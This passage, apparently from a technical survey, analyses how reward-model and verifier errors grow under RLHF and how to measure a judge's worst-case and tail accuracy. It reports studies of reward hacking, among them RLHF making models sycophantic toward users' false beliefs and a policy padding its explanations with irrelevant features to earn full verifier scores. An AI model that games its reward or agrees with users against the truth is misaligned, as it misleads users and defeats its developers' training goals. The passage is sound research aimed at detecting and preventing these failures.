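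Pooling all responses would reverse the ranking, with A at 64% and B at 32%. The pooled set includes distributions in which A's bad prompts appear 16 times as often as they really do.

Since min(1, Np) cannot exceed 1, errors do the least harm when they are concentrated on a few prompts and the most when they are spread evenly. For a judge with an overall error rate of 2%, the worst-case error at N = 16 can be anywhere from 2% to 32%. If all its errors fall on a tenth of the prompts, where it is wrong on 20% of responses, the worst-case error is 10%. Two judges with the same average accuracy can therefore have very different worst-case errors.

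If the KL budget is an average over prompts, as it usually is in training, the worst cases of A and B stay the same. A's errors can't grow however the policy divides the budget. B's prompts are all alike, and each further nat adds fewer errors than the last, so dividing the budget evenly produces the most errors. For a judge whose errors vary across prompts, an averaged budget lowers worst-case accuracy, because the policy can use more of the budget on prompts where each nat adds the most errors.

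If the training prompts differ from the prompts used to test the judge, that difference needs its own term. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) bounds a reward model's error after such a shift with a coefficient based on chi-squared divergence. The coefficient factors into a part for the prompts and a part for the policy, and only the policy's part depends on how hard a developer optimizes.

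Although A is preferable, training on it may teach the policy to answer badly on the 4% of prompts where its rewards are wrong throughout. The damage is confined to those prompts, whereas B's errors could affect a third of all responses, depending on how B scores the responses it gets wrong.

### Errors among the top-scored responses

Worst-case accuracy allows the policy to seek out a judge's errors wherever they lie, but training seeks out high scores. Tail accuracy takes account of this. For each prompt, let t(x) be the score that only 1/N of the reference policy's responses reach. The tail error is

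T(s) = E[ e(x, y) | s(x, y) ≥ t(x) ]

averaged over prompts, with y drawn from the reference policy, and tail accuracy is 1 − T(s).

If two judges are each wrong on 2% of responses to every prompt and N is 16, both have an average accuracy of 98% and a worst-case accuracy of 68%. The tail is the top-scored sixteenth of responses. If the first judge's errors are unrelated to its scores, 2% of the responses in its tail are errors. If all of the second judge's errors are in its tail, they make up 32% of it. A third judge with the same error rate, whose errors all have low scores, would have the same average and worst-case accuracy but a tail error of zero.

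A policy that samples only from the top-scored sixteenth of responses has a density ratio of at most 16, so it is in the reachable set, and its tail error can't exceed the worst-case error. The two errors are equal when the judge gives its highest scores to the responses it misjudges. A developer who knows only how often the judge errs must allow for the worst case. Using the tail error also requires knowing how the judge scores the responses it misjudges.

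Tail accuracy is close, but not identical, to the accuracy of the responses that best-of-N returns. Best-of-16 returns a response from the top-scored sixteenth only 64% of the time, because sometimes none of the 16 draws scores that high. If the second judge's errors are spread evenly through its tail and occur nowhere else, best-of-16 returns a wrong response about 21% of the time, compared with an error rate of 32% within the tail.

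Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose the closest published metric, RETA, in *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models*. RETA takes the share η of responses that the judge scores highest, averages the oracle's scores for them, and divides by the oracle's average for all responses to the same prompt. A judge that scores at random gets 1. They average over the whole top share because a measure based on one response was unstable, and its results changed noticeably when they used the response the judge ranked second instead of the one it ranked first. They also prove that RETA converges as the number of sampled responses grows.

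RETA measures the quality of the top-scored responses, and the division gives prompts different weights. Suppose the oracle marks each response as good or bad and η is one sixteenth. If half of a prompt's responses are good, a perfect judge's top sixteenth contains only good ones, and the judge scores 1/0.5 = 2. If only 5% are good, they make up 80% of the top sixteenth, and the judge scores 0.8/0.05 = 16. The average over prompts therefore depends mostly on prompts where good responses are rare, and it can rank two judges differently from tail accuracy as defined here.

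### Errors of different sizes

The other cause that Hu and colleagues identify, the right-or-wrong loss, disappears if the criterion measures how far each score is from the true quality. Suppose one judge is off by 0.05 on every response, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and another is right on 99 responses in 100 but off by 0.5 on the remaining one. The average absolute error is 0.05 for the first judge and 0.005 for the second, so the second looks ten times as good. Under a density-ratio cap of N, the first judge's worst-case average stays at 0.05, while the second's is 0.005N, up to 0.5. The second judge therefore does worse once N exceeds 10, even with all responses in one pool.

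Often a developer knows only the mean squared error ε² on the reference policy's responses, and change-of-measure bounds show how much worse the error can become on another policy. In the notation used here, the bound from *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* reads

E[ |s − q| ] under π ≤ √( (1 + χ²) · ε² )

where q(x, y) is again the true quality. Under a density-ratio cap of N, 1 + χ² is at most N, so the average error is at most ε√N. Both judges in the example have ε = 0.05, and at N = 100 the bound is 0.5. The second judge reaches it and the first does not come close. With only ε to go on, a developer has to assume that every judge is like the second one.

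Best-of-N can do this badly. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, show that on any single prompt, the judge's errors make it lose at most about √(Nε²) in true quality compared with a good policy close to the reference policy. They also construct cases where it loses that much, up to logarithmic factors. In these cases, the misjudged responses are rare under the reference policy, so they start to matter only when N is large. They caution that mean squared error may not be the tightest measure of a judge's mistakes, which would make the bound pessimistic for many real judges.

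Bakshi and Bose sharpen the change-of-measure bound. An error that is the same for every response does not change how responses rank, so they subtract the average error and use only the error's standard deviation, σₑ, over the reference distribution. The gain in true quality then differs from the gain in score by at most σₑ√χ², which is zero when the policy has not moved from the reference. For right-or-wrong errors, the same step gives the chi-squared formula above. With p = 2% and an unmoved policy, that formula gives the correct error rate of 2%, while the uncentred bound allows 14%.

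The error spread has to be measured on the responses the judge will score. In the robot experiments of Bakshi and Bose, one learned scorer ordered 88% of held-out pairs correctly, but its scores correlated at only 0.07 with the true returns of the plans the robot was choosing between. Another scorer's correlation with the true reward was only 0.08 step by step on its labelled data, but 0.66 on the robot's candidate plans. These were small networks in simulated tasks, so the figures may not carry over to language models, but the error rate on one set of responses did not predict the error rate on another.

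### Two other worst cases

Worst-group accuracy is a judge's lowest accuracy across several categories of prompt, such as mathematics, coding and safety. Worst-case accuracy varies the responses instead of the prompts. If the 4% of prompts on which judge A always fails make up one category, its worst-group accuracy is zero and its worst-case accuracy at N = 16 is 96%. Judge B has a worst-group accuracy of 98% and a worst-case accuracy of 68%. The two criteria would choose different judges, and a developer who wants to protect users with one particular kind of request may need both.

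Another worst case concerns uncertainty about the reward itself. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, treat the reward for a response as a range of plausible values, for instance the scores from several reward models trained separately. They replace the score with

−β ln E[ exp(−r/β) ]

where r runs over the plausible rewards and β controls the caution. If eight models score a response at 0.9 and two score it at 0.1, the average is 0.74 and the minimum is 0.1. With β = 0.5 the formula gives 0.61. A very large β leads back to the average and a very small one to the minimum.

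The mathematics closely resembles the KL formula above, but here the adversary chooses a reward for a given response, while for worst-case accuracy it chooses a policy for a given set of errors. The result is a more cautious score to train on. It cannot show how accurate a judge is, because no oracle is involved. If all ten models share a mistake, they agree and the formula makes no correction. Bakshi and Bose found that disagreement among five scorers trained on the same labels understated the true error spread by a factor of up to 2.8.

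### From single responses to pairs

Average accuracy uses pairs because a reward model's score for a single response is not right or wrong by itself. The definitions above still apply if each response is compared with the reference policy's responses. Let h(x, y) be the share of reference responses to prompt x that the judge ranks in the wrong order relative to y. Then h can replace the loss L in every formula above, and its average over the reference policy is the ordinary error rate on pairs.

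*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* also compares one response from the new policy with one from the reference policy when it extends its bound to pairs. The bound then applies to differences between scores, so any constant that the judge adds to all scores for the same prompt cancels out. Such a constant does not affect which response wins, and preference data cannot determine it.

Because h can take any value between 0 and 1, judges with similar accuracy on pairs can have very different worst cases. The judge that scores a one-in-1,000 bad response above everything else misorders 0.2% of random pairs. Its h is almost 1 for the bad response and 0.001 for every other response. At N = 16 its worst case is 1.7%, a little over half the 3.2% obtained by multiplying 0.2% by 16. At N = 1,000 it is 99.9%. The rival judge misorders 5% of pairs, all between middling responses. If middling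 responses are half of all responses and the errors fall evenly on them, neither h nor the worst case ever exceeds 10%. The first judge is therefore the better choice only up to an N of about 100.

Both responses could instead be drawn from the new policy, since reinforcement learning often compares a policy's responses with one another. If the bad response makes up a share b of the output, the judge misorders 2b(1 − b) of these pairs. This error rate is 3.1% when b is 1.6%, and it peaks at 50% when b is one half. It falls to zero as the policy collapses onto the bad response, because every pair then consists of two identical responses. When the collapsed policy's responses are compared with responses from the reference policy, the error rate is 99.9%.

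## Which judge errors grow under training

Tail and worst-case accuracy both count ordering mistakes, so a judge that scores every success above every failure is perfect by both measures. Training against that judge can still make one kind of failure more common, because how fast a response's probability grows depends on the sizes of its own score and the scores of competing responses, not only on their order.

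### From scores to probabilities

A short derivation shows why the exponential tilt is the optimum under a KL penalty. For a single prompt, let Z be the average of exp(s(y)/λ) over the reference policy's responses, and let

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(s(y)/λ) / Z

Writing out KL(π ‖ π*) and rearranging the terms gives, for any policy π,

E[ s(y) ] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀) = λ ln Z − λ · KL(π ‖ π*)

with y drawn from π. The left side is the training objective. On the right, λ ln Z is the same for every policy, and KL(π ‖ π*) is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*. The objective is therefore highest at π*.

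For a class of responses C, such as all answers that flatter the user, let p be its share of the reference policy's output and M the average of exp(s/λ) within the class. Its share under the tilt is p · M/Z, so it grows exactly when M exceeds Z. Under weak optimization, when λ is large compared with the differences between scores, exp(s/λ) is close to 1 + s/λ and

new share ≈ p · [ 1 + (mean score of C − mean score of all responses) / λ ]

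A class of responses then becomes more common if its mean score exceeds that of the responses it competes with, regardless of its true quality.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this rule to explain why RLHF often makes models more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with a user's false belief. If agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones, weak optimization makes agreement more common. If p is the initial share of agreeing answers, the exact change in that share is p(1 − p) times the difference between the average of exp(s/λ) over agreeing answers and its average over correcting ones, divided by Z. Because p(1 − p) is close to zero for a model that almost always corrects the user, weak optimization against the same judge would barely change that model. In their experiments, such score gaps were common and shifted behaviour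 in every configuration.

Shapira and colleagues also show that the direction can reverse as λ falls, because a few very high scores dominate the average of exp(s/λ). Suppose 20% of answers agree with the user and the rest correct the user. The correcting answers all score 0.5, while 99% of the agreeing answers score 0.3 and the other 1% score 1. At λ = 0.25, the tilt reduces agreement from 20% to 11%. At λ = 0.05, it raises agreement to 98%. Tail accuracy would detect this judge's error, because its top-scored responses are bad.

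### Failures that grow under a perfect ranking

Tail accuracy cannot detect the opposite case. Suppose 30% of the reference policy's responses are successes that score 0.8, 15% are plausible failures that score 0.7, and 55% are plain failures that score 0.2. The mean score is 0.455.

| λ | Successes | Plausible failures | Plain failures | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 30% | 15% | 55% | 0 |
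| 1 | 41% | 18% | 41% | 0.04 |
| 0.25 | 67% | 22% | 11% | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 84% | 15% | 0.4% | 0.85 |
| 0.05 | 94% | 6% | under 0.01% | 1.01 |

Plausible failures score well above the mean, so at first they replace plain failures, just as successes do. Their share peaks at about 22%. Once few plain failures remain, successes start to replace the plausible ones, but the share of plausible failures drops below its starting level only when λ is below about 0.1. Under best-of-N, their share also rises and then falls. It is 19% at N = 2 and 0.3% at N = 16.

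The judge scores every success above every failure, so its worst-case accuracy on pairs of one success and one failure is 100% for any reachable set of policies.

At λ = 0.25, total failures fall from 70% to 33%, which is an improvement if all failures are equally bad. But plausible failures may do more harm because users are less likely to notice them. At this λ, a plausible failure would have to be about six times as harmful as a plain one to cancel the benefit of having fewer plain failures. An oracle that graded harm this way would rank plausible failures below plain ones, and the judge would then misorder 16.5% of random pairs. An answer key that only marks responses right or wrong would not reveal these errors.

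Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, saw this pattern in robots that, after training, completed a task more often but also performed it on the wrong object more often. They add that the relevant mean is that of the responses a class can replace. For a language model, those are the other responses to the same prompt. Suppose half the prompts are easy, with 60% successes, 30% plausible failures and 10% plain failures, and the other half are hard, with only plain failures. Pooled together, the responses are 30% successes, 15% plausible failures and 55% plain failures, as before. But the mean score on easy prompts is 0.71, so plausible failures score slightly below average. At λ = 0.25 they fall from 15% of all output to 12%, whereas the pooled calculation predicts a rise to 22%.

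### When training departs from the tilt

If a verifier only accepts or rejects, the tilt multiplies the probability of every accepted response to a prompt by the same factor. Correct responses that the verifier accepts never become less likely, so under the tilt the true success rate cannot fall. In the "python" experiments of Egashira and colleagues, however, it fell almost to zero. The tilt assumes that each response's probability can change independently, but in a neural network, making one response more likely also affects similar ones.

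Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when this kind of training lowers correctness. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as unit tests.) They assume that the verifier never rejects a correct response and that training follows the exact gradient in very small steps. Let p be the share of responses that the verifier accepts and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong, so that p(1 − q) is the share of correct responses. At some point in training, reward rises while correctness falls if and only if, at some moment,

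p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p)

For example, if acceptance rises from 50% to 51% while the share of accepted responses that are wrong rises from 20% to 22%, the reward increases even though accepted, correct responses fall from 40% to 39.8% of all responses.

Moya and colleagues split the growth of q, the share of accepted errors, into two terms. The first depends on how the network generalizes. It is positive when the parameter changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct responses, and it can be negative. The second term is never negative and is proportional to q, because accepted errors contribute to the gradient in proportion to how common they are. A larger q therefore increases the pressure towards more errors, unless generalization counteracts it. Two policies with the same verifier and the same initial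 q could still move in opposite directions, so the judge's scores alone are not enough to predict whether q will rise or fall.

### Over-scoring and under-scoring

A judge makes an over-scoring error when it scores a bad response too high, such as when a verifier accepts a wrong answer. It makes an under-scoring error when it scores a good response too low. Both errors count equally against the judge's accuracy.

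When a verifier's errors are random, neither accepting wrong answers nor rejecting right ones is clearly worse for training. If the verifier makes each kind of error at a fixed rate, whatever the response looks like, the average training signal is multiplied by 1 minus the sum of the two rates. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments on code generation that held this factor at 0.3. The model's final score was 16.0 when most errors were rejections of good code and 14.6 when most were acceptances of bad code, compared with 20.8 without errors. A study of school mathematics problems found instead that rejecting right answers did more damage.

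The direction of the judge's errors matters much more when they follow a feature that the policy can learn to produce. Suppose 1% of responses have some feature, all other responses score the same, and λ is 0.1. If the judge scores responses with the feature 0.5 too high, the tilt raises their share from 1% to 60%. If it scores them 0.5 too low, their share falls to 0.007%. The effect of underscoring is limited because it can remove at most the original 1%, while overscoring can spread the feature to most of the output.

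Under-scoring does more harm when it suppresses the good responses the policy needs to learn. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers recognize only 35–58% of correct answers to general science questions. In another study they summarize, correcting a checker's wrongful rejections raised the final score from 51.82 to 54.46. That loss is modest compared with the collapse that some over-scoring errors cause.

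Over-scoring errors don't always spread either. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied programming tasks whose test suites consistently accept the same wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi report that these errors inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, yet accuracy on held-out tests differed by only 0.20. This is probably because a wrong program that passes one task's weak tests doesn't help on the next task. A word like "python", by contrast, earns reward on every prompt, so its reward accumulates across the training set.

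### Measuring direction before training

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed test of whether the direction of a judge's errors predicts harm. The task is to explain access decisions, chosen because a program can compute the true reward exactly. A rulebook allows or blocks an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the user's role and whether the message contains credentials. There are 124,416 possible cases. The model explains a decision in a few sentences, and a program extracts the features the explanation cites.

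For each case, another program lists every minimal sufficient reason, a smallest set of features that guarantees the decision regardless of the others. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to at least one such reason. Recall is how much of the best-matching reason the explanation covers. The true reward combines precision and recall into an F1 score, their harmonic mean, and penalizes explanations that are too long or state the wrong decision.

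Arunkumar and colleagues then degraded this reward in seven ways. An outcome-only verifier checks only the stated decision. A sufficiency verifier rewards any set of features that guarantees the decision, however many irrelevant ones it includes, and a recall-only verifier also ignores precision. A noisy verifier randomly flips whether each feature counts as cited. A coarse verifier cannot distinguish related features, and an outdated one lacks a rule. The seventh verifier uses a language model instead of a program to extract features.

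Before looking at any policy, they scored specially written explanations, some faithful, some incomplete and some padded with every feature. They measured selection error, the probability that a verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, counting ties as half. Selection error is one minus average accuracy, measured here on examples chosen to expose particular weaknesses. They also measured the signed gap, the verifier's average score minus the true average, and called a verifier optimistic if the gap is positive and pessimistic if it is negative.

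They then trained a model with 4 billion parameters for 150 steps against each verifier. The model's true reward started at 0.731. The table shows the results, with two figures where they ran two random seeds. A step gives a learning signal only if the eight responses sampled for a case receive different scores.

| Verifier used as reward | Selection error | Signed gap | Steps with a learning signal | True reward after training |
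|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 93%, 84% | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | 55%, 66% | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 50% | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 9% | 0.714 |
| Noise on 15% of features | 0.192 | −0.060 | 100% | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noise on 30% of features | 0.351 | −0.117 | 100% | 0.641 |
| Outdated rulebook | 0.066 | −0.083 | 89%, 97% | 0.875, 0.840 |
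| Coarse categories | 0.036 | +0.020 | 94%, 92% | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Language model | 0.090 | −0.067 | 83% | 0.865 |

By the end of training, the sufficiency verifier's score on held-out cases was 0.940, while true reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features. One late explanation cited eight features, five of them irrelevant, and received full marks. The explanations did not get longer, so a check on length would have missed the problem. Training against the outcome-only verifier failed because almost every response stated the right decision and got the same score, so the model had nothing to learn from.

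Arunkumar and colleagues summarize the runs by

damage ≈ β · (selection error) · (share of steps with a learning signal)

where damage is the shortfall in true reward compared with exact training. They estimate β at 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones, which makes optimistic errors about 2.3 times as damaging.

That ratio depends heavily on the last factor in the formula. In the table, the sufficiency verifier and the verifier with 15% noise have similar selection errors and end at similar true rewards, although their gaps have opposite signs. Fitting damage to selection error alone, using the published figures for each run, gives a slope of about 0.60 for optimistic verifiers and 0.76 for pessimistic ones. Optimistic errors did more damage only when damage is measured per step that taught the model something, and the optimistic verifiers produced fewer such steps.

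A replication with different software supports the asymmetry more directly. With the same size of adapter (the small set of weights that training updates) as in the original, the sufficiency verifier lowered true reward by 0.083, the recall-only verifier by 0.122, and 15% noise by 0.018. The ratio of the two slopes was 3.2, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 10.5. The sufficiency verifier lowered true reward in all ten replication runs, and by more than two standard errors in seven.

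The size of the damage did not replicate. It was 0.218 in the original runs and between 0.017 and 0.096 in the replication. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several explanations, including the size and numerical precision of the adapter, but none accounted for the difference. They found that a better-trained starting model was more vulnerable. In one pair of runs, preparing the starting model for longer raised the damage from 0.017 to 0.087, which suggests a model must be reasonably competent before it can exploit the flaw.

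All the trained models had about 4 billion parameters, and every measurable case of damage came from one family of synthetic rulebooks. When the researchers trained on nine real access policies and tested on five others, the task was so easy that most training steps gave no signal and any damage was indistinguishable from zero. The results support checking the direction of a judge's errors as well as their rate, but they don't give developers a formula for predicting how much training will reduce quality.

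### A small average error is no guarantee

The signed gap is an average, so it can hide a rare error in either direction. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, prove how bad the consequences can be. They measure a policy by its regret, which is 0 for the best possible policy and 1 for the worst. They call a source of training data safe if every reward model with a small enough average error on it leads to a policy with low regret.

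Their theorem for RLHF assumes that the reference policy gives every response some positive probability, which is true of language models, and that every prompt has at least one response that is truly bad and sufficiently unlikely under the reference policy. Under these assumptions, data sampled from the reference policy is not safe, because some reward model predicts preferences on that data as accurately as required, yet the policy that maximizes its reward under a KL penalty still has high regret.

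Suppose that ordinary responses have a true quality of 0.8 and the reward model scores them correctly, but it over-scores a worthless response that appears once in a million draws from the reference policy. With λ = 0.1, the tilt makes that response half of the trained policy's output if its score is 2.18. The average error on the reference policy's responses is then only about two millionths. If the response were ten times rarer, adding 0.23 to its score would still make it half of the output, so the average error can keep shrinking while the damage stays the same.

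Fluri and colleagues also prove that training without a penalty guarantees low regret if the average error is small enough, but the permitted error is proportional to the probability of the least likely response in the data. No developer could measure an error that small for a language model, where a single meaningless string can have a probability of one in 10^43. More and better data may not help either. If there are 100 harmful styles of answer with no responses in common, at least one of them must make up 1% or less of any dataset, and a reward model could get that entire style wrong while its average error stays around 1%.

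The theorem shows that a disastrous reward model exists, but not how often ordinary training would produce one. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge this and call their results weak evidence about current methods. The construction also needs scores with no upper limit. If scores cannot exceed 1, over-scoring the worthless response multiplies its probability by at most e², or about 7, so it remains extremely rare. A fixed KL budget also helps. A policy that gives a one-in-a-million response half the time has a KL divergence of 6.2 nats, so a developer who stops at 2 nats never reaches it. The argument is therefore strongest against judging a reward model by its average error alone and then training at a fixed λ without watching the divergence.

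### Errors that do nothing, and errors that help

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, reach a more reassuring conclusion about rare responses. They study policy gradient training, which moves the policy step by step towards higher reward, and classify errors by their effect on how fast true reward rises. Their policy gives each response a logit, a number whose exponential is proportional to the response's probability. In the simplest case, the logit changes at a rate equal to the response's probability times its advantage, which here is its score minus the policy's average score.

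An error usually does no harm if the over-scored response still scores below the policy's average, because the response then has a negative advantage and training lowers its logit. An error on a very unlikely response also has little effect, because training raises a low probability slowly. This fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that policies first exploit the errors they already produce often.

The disagreement with Fluri and colleagues is mostly about how long training runs. The tilt describes the end of training, when even a response that started with a one-in-a-million probability has had time to become more likely. The guarantee in Shang and colleagues covers a limited period T, and the starting probability it allows shrinks exponentially with T, so it is useful for short runs but gives very little protection in long ones.

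Some judge errors help training. Suppose the best response is worth 1 and starts at 1% of the output, a mediocre one is worth 0.8 and starts at 20%, and everything else is worth −1. The policy's average is then −0.62. Under an exact judge, the mediocre response's logit initially grows about 17.5 times as fast as the best response's, mainly because the mediocre response is 20 times as common. The mediocre response can then take over the output and stall training for a very long time. A judge that wrongly gives it a low score avoids this and lets the best response grow directly.

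Shang and colleagues found a practical version of this in instruction following. They asked a small model to satisfy two constraints at once, such as starting the response with a verb. When one constraint was much easier than the other, giving half marks for each could teach the model only the easier one, while rewarding only full success could teach it both. This did not always happen, and half marks sometimes worked better. Their theory also assumes exact gradients, a single prompt and a very simple policy.

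They used the theory to build a harm-aware accuracy, which ignores a misordered pair if the worse response scores below the policy's average. They trained four language models against 13 reward models each, using another reward model as the oracle. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing a reward model by it usually lost less true reward. But the correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. Giving less weight to pairs with unlikely responses did not consistently improve the results. Ignoring harmless misorderings captures only part of what makes a judge good for training, and an accuracy measure built this way cannot detect failures that grow without causing a misordering.

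### What a better criterion would weigh

The tilt suggests a way to count those failures too. For each prompt x, define a threshold τ(x) = λ ln Z(x). Under weak optimization it is close to the mean score of the reference policy's responses, and it rises towards the highest score as λ falls. The tilt multiplies the probability of each response by

g(x, y) = exp( (s(x, y) − τ(x)) / λ )

so a response grows if it scores above the threshold and shrinks if it scores below. Let b(x, y) be the harm a response does, with 0 for an acceptable one. A judge's harmful growth is then

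E[ b(x, y) · max(g(x, y) − 1, 0) ]

averaged over prompts and the reference policy's responses. Bad responses that score below the threshold add nothing, and neither do under-scored good ones. The size of an over-scoring error counts exponentially, as it does under the tilt. And because τ(x) depends on all the responses to a prompt, a failure that scores 0.7 may count on a hard prompt but not on an easy one.

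In the three-class example at λ = 0.25, with b = 1 for every failure, harmful growth is 0.07, the rise in plausible failures from 15% to 22%. A second judge might score plausible failures at 0.4 and give everything else the same score as the first. Both judges rank every success above every failure, but the second has no harmful growth. Training against it to the same KL divergence of 0.44 nats would reduce plausible failures to about 9%.

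No published study appears to have tested this measure. A judge that gave every response the same score would have no harmful growth, but the policy would learn nothing from it, so a developer still has to check that good responses outscore bad ones. Small differences between scores also slow training. The tilt does not account for how a network generalizes from one response to another, and it describes where training ends up rather than which errors grow first. A sample from the reference policy will usually miss a one-in-a-million response, however high its score. For errors that rare, the developer still needs a worst case over the reachable set, with the loss restricted to bad responses that score above the threshold.

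## Ways to estimate tail accuracy before training

To estimate a judge's tail accuracy before training, a developer needs responses to test the judge on and an oracle to label them. The methods differ mainly in where the responses come from, which also determines whether the result is an estimate, a lower bound, or a warning. An estimate gets closer to the true tail error as the sample grows. A lower bound comes from finding a policy within the optimization budget that reaches a certain error, so the worst-case error must be at least that large. A warning shows that the judge makes some error, but not whether training could make that error common.

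### Labelling the top-scored responses

The most direct method is to sample many responses to each prompt from the reference policy, score them with the judge, and have the oracle label the top-scored 1/N. The share of these that the judge gets wrong estimates the tail error. The tail error can't exceed the worst-case error under a density-ratio cap of N, so apart from sampling error, the estimate is also a lower bound on that worst case.

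With 256 responses per prompt and N = 16, testing one judge takes 16 labels per prompt. Another judge will rank different responses at the top, so testing five judges may take up to 80. Labelling all 256 costs more at first, but the developer can then test any number of other judges without buying new labels.

RETA is the oracle's average score for the share η of responses that a judge scores highest, divided by the oracle's average score for all responses to the same prompt. To build a benchmark for it, Chen and colleagues labelled every response. They chose 100 prompts from the test split of a public dataset of conversations with an assistant, using a sampling method that favours prompts unlike one another. The reference policy, Llama2-7B-Chat, generated 256 responses to each. GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 10 by comparing it with a reference answer, and the average of ten such scores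 served as the true quality. Labelling the 25,600 responses cost $199.3, or about 0.8 cents each. Chen and colleagues put the cost at $61.4 with Claude-3-Sonnet as the oracle and $10.0 with GPT-3.5-turbo.

The estimate uses smaller pools of n responses redrawn from the 256, because ranking all 256 once and averaging the top ones gives a result that depends too much on which responses happened to be sampled. The pool size n ranges from 3 × 256^(2/3) to 5 × 256^(2/3), or from 121 to 201. For each n, the method draws 200 pools, averages the oracle's scores for the top share of each pool, and divides by the prompt's overall average. The final figure averages over prompts and all values of n. Much smaller pools would misplace the threshold for the top share, and pools close to 256 gave unstable results.

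The table shows six of the ten judges they tested. RMv1-7B is one of five that they trained themselves.

| Judge | Test accuracy | Accuracy on pairs of reference-policy responses | RETA at η = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starling-7B | 70.64% | 77.38% | 1.0626 |
| Deberta-0.3B | 71.68% | 76.68% | 1.0608 |
| RMv1-7B | 74.95% | 73.30% | 1.0567 |
| Ziya-7B | 65.72% | 72.01% | 1.0390 |
| RAFT-3B | 83.34% | 42.77% | 1.0363 |
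| Pythia-1.4B | 63.21% | 42.48% | 1.0322 |
| Perfect judge | 100% | 100% | 1.1840 |

RAFT-3B has the highest test accuracy of the ten reward models but ranks ninth on RETA. A developer choosing by test accuracy would select it over Starling-7B, even though its top quarter of responses is only 3.6% better than the average response, compared with 6.3% for Starling-7B.

Most of this reversal already appears in the middle column, which shows ordinary average accuracy on the reference policy's responses, with GPT-4 as the oracle. Across all ten judges, the ranking by this measure is almost the same as RETA's (a rank correlation of 0.90), while the ranking by test accuracy is nearly unrelated to RETA's (0.12). Changing the responses and the oracle therefore mattered far more than concentrating on the top quarter. Chen and colleagues distrust the middle column because Ziya-7B does fairly well on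 it and poorly on most other measures, but Ziya-7B ranks seventh on it and eighth on RETA, so the two nearly agree.

They also suspect that RAFT-3B's training data included test examples. If so, 83.34% overstates its average accuracy too, and the reversal is mostly evidence against using a contaminated test.

A top quarter is also a shallow tail. It corresponds to a density-ratio cap of 4, or a KL divergence of at most 1.4 nats, while Gao and colleagues took best-of-N to about 10 nats. Smaller shares give noisier results but can change how the judges rank. One judge that averages five output scores did at least as well as its single-output counterpart for shares down to 1/32, but did worse for smaller shares.

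The use of GPT-4 as the oracle is a further weakness. Chen and colleagues checked the ranking by comparing each judge's top 64 responses with GPT-4's own answers, and RAFT-3B again came ninth. But GPT-4 also decided these comparisons, so the check would not reveal its biases. The ranking also depends on the prompts, as Ziya-7B came second on a smaller benchmark of two-turn conversations. Most importantly, Chen and colleagues have not tested whether RETA predicts the outcome of RLHF. They used one capable chat model for every judge, and suggest that a developer choosing a training reward could use the initial policy instead.

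### Reweighting a labelled sample

A random sample from the reference policy can also stand in for the output of a trained policy if the developer gives more weight to the responses that training would favour. For the exponential tilt, the judge's estimated error rate on one prompt is

Σ eᵢ exp(sᵢ/λ) / Σ exp(sᵢ/λ)

where sᵢ is the judge's score for the i-th response and eᵢ is 1 if the judge gets it wrong. Suppose the developer labels 100 responses. Of the 98 that the judge gets right, 90 score 0.5 and 8 score 0.7, while the 2 that it gets wrong score 0.9. The unweighted error rate is 2%. With λ = 0.1, the reweighted rate is 42%.

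For best-of-N, the weights depend only on rank. Among M labelled responses, the one that the judge ranks r-th gets the weight

C(M − r, N − 1) / C(M, N)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the probability that the response ranks highest in a random subset of N. With M = 256 and N = 16, the top response gets a weight of 6.25% and the second gets 5.9%. Chen and colleagues credit earlier work with this estimator, which covers every N up to M without new labels.

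The labels don't depend on any judge, so all candidates can share them. A developer can also use them to estimate the other quantities defined earlier. Each prompt's unweighted error rate p(x) goes into min(1, N · p(x)) to estimate the worst case, and replacing eᵢ with the harm of each response gives the harmful growth. Under weak optimization, a developer can simply compare a failure's mean score with the mean score of the responses it competes with, as Luo and colleagues do in *CriticHack*.

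Reweighting gives an estimate for the policies along the path that one judge sets, which are the policies the developer would expect to see. It cannot account for responses missing from the sample, so if none of the 100 responses is an over-scored error, the estimate is zero for every λ. Heavy weights also make the result depend on a few labels.

The estimate also assumes that training follows the tilt. The "python" experiments of Egashira and colleagues show that this assumption can fail badly. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) tests a related shortcut in real training runs. It uses the frozen starting policy to calculate how strongly the expected update would push the policy towards hacking. The sign of this push did not correctly predict the outcome of every run.

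### Matched pairs of good and hacked responses

If the reference policy rarely shows a flaw that worries the developer, the developer can write examples of it instead of sampling until it appears. Each test item pairs a good response with a copy that has that one flaw added, and the judge passes the item if it scores the good response higher.

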